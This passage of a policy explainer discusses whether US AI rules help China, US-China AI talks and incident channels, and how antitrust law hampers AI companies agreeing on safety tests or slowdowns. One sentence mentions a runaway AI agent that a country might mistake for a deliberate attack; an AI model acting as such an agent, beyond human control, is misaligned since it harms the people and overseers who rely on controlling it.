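People who oppose AI rules in the United States often argue that any delay will help China. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has made winning the AI race against China a central aim and treats burdensome regulation as an obstacle. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, writes that the administration has used this argument even against basic transparency rules. She says the argument has been "debunked", because California's disclosure law took effect in January and the state is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. But that law is light and has been in force for less than a year, so its record can't show what strict licensing would do.

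How much a rule would help China depends on what it delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and a new rule holds back every release for two weeks of tests. American customers would get each model two weeks later, so the lead in products would shrink to about five and a half months. The delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next, because a company can train the next model while it tests the last. The loss would be larger if the tests tied up researchers and computers that the next model needed. A cap on the computing used in training would slow development itself, so the concern about helping China is a much stronger argument against such a cap.

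Some rules would protect America's lead over China. If Chinese spies stole an American model's weights, China could catch up in a day, so requiring companies to guard their weights serves both safety and national strength. China also regulates its own companies. Since 2023, they have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the public, although officials largely check for political content.

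The Trump administration has restricted American companies when it thought a model was dangerous enough. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That must have cost Anthropic sales abroad.

If the United States and China both fear falling behind, they are in much the same position as the two racing companies, and an agreement could help them both. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

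US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A channel for incidents could keep either country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But neither country has announced a limit on its developers that the other could check, so the talks have not yet given either one a reason to worry less about the race.

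The EU hopes to bring more countries into such talks. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterms, hoping that a weakened Trump and a Democratic Congress would be more open to one.

### Why can't the companies just agree to slow down?

If governments don't require tests, A and B in the two-company race could try to agree on them privately. But antitrust law, which protects competition, makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to delay their products looks a lot like a promise to limit supply. Customers who prove such an agreement cost them money can collect three times their losses.

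Good intentions may not be a sufficient defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said this amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful, and that only Congress could make an exception for that reason.

Companies can also use joint technical work to do less for the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers who met to discuss safety could likewise agree not to test their models for more than 20 days, and each would save money without losing customers to a more careful rival.

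On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, since rivals who reach the same opinion separately haven't broken the law. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition. And the subscribers must show that the alleged agreement harmed them, for example by depriving them of a better model they would otherwise have by now.

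Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage cooperation if it leads lawyers to tell executives to stop discussing safety with rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably already share a method for detecting dangerous behavior, because it helps them all make better products, but an agreement on release dates would be much harder to defend.

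In November 2026 most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators can issue guidance quickly and withdraw it if companies abuse it. But even if the Justice Department says in a letter that it won't object to a plan, private customers such as subscribers can still sue, and only Congress can remove that risk.

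Congress has created narrow antitrust protections before. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to Roll Call. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an amendment to the 2027 defense bill on collaboration against AI security risks, according to the Congressional Record. The amendment uses the 2015 law's antitrust definitions. A 1984 law limits customers who sue over a joint research project to their actual losses, instead of three times that amount, if the companies told the government about the project in advance. Congress could offer similar terms for joint safety tests and require the companies to publish what they agreed to.

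An exemption for slowing down would be harder to control. Suppose the leading developers agreed to release fewer models, and the reduced competition let them raise prices by 5%. If the imaginary company kept its customers, it would collect another $2.5 billion a year, so it would have a strong reason to find the next model dangerous too. If Congress wants every developer to spend three months on tests, it can require the tests by law. The companies would then need no agreement with each other, and none could profit by stretching three months into six.
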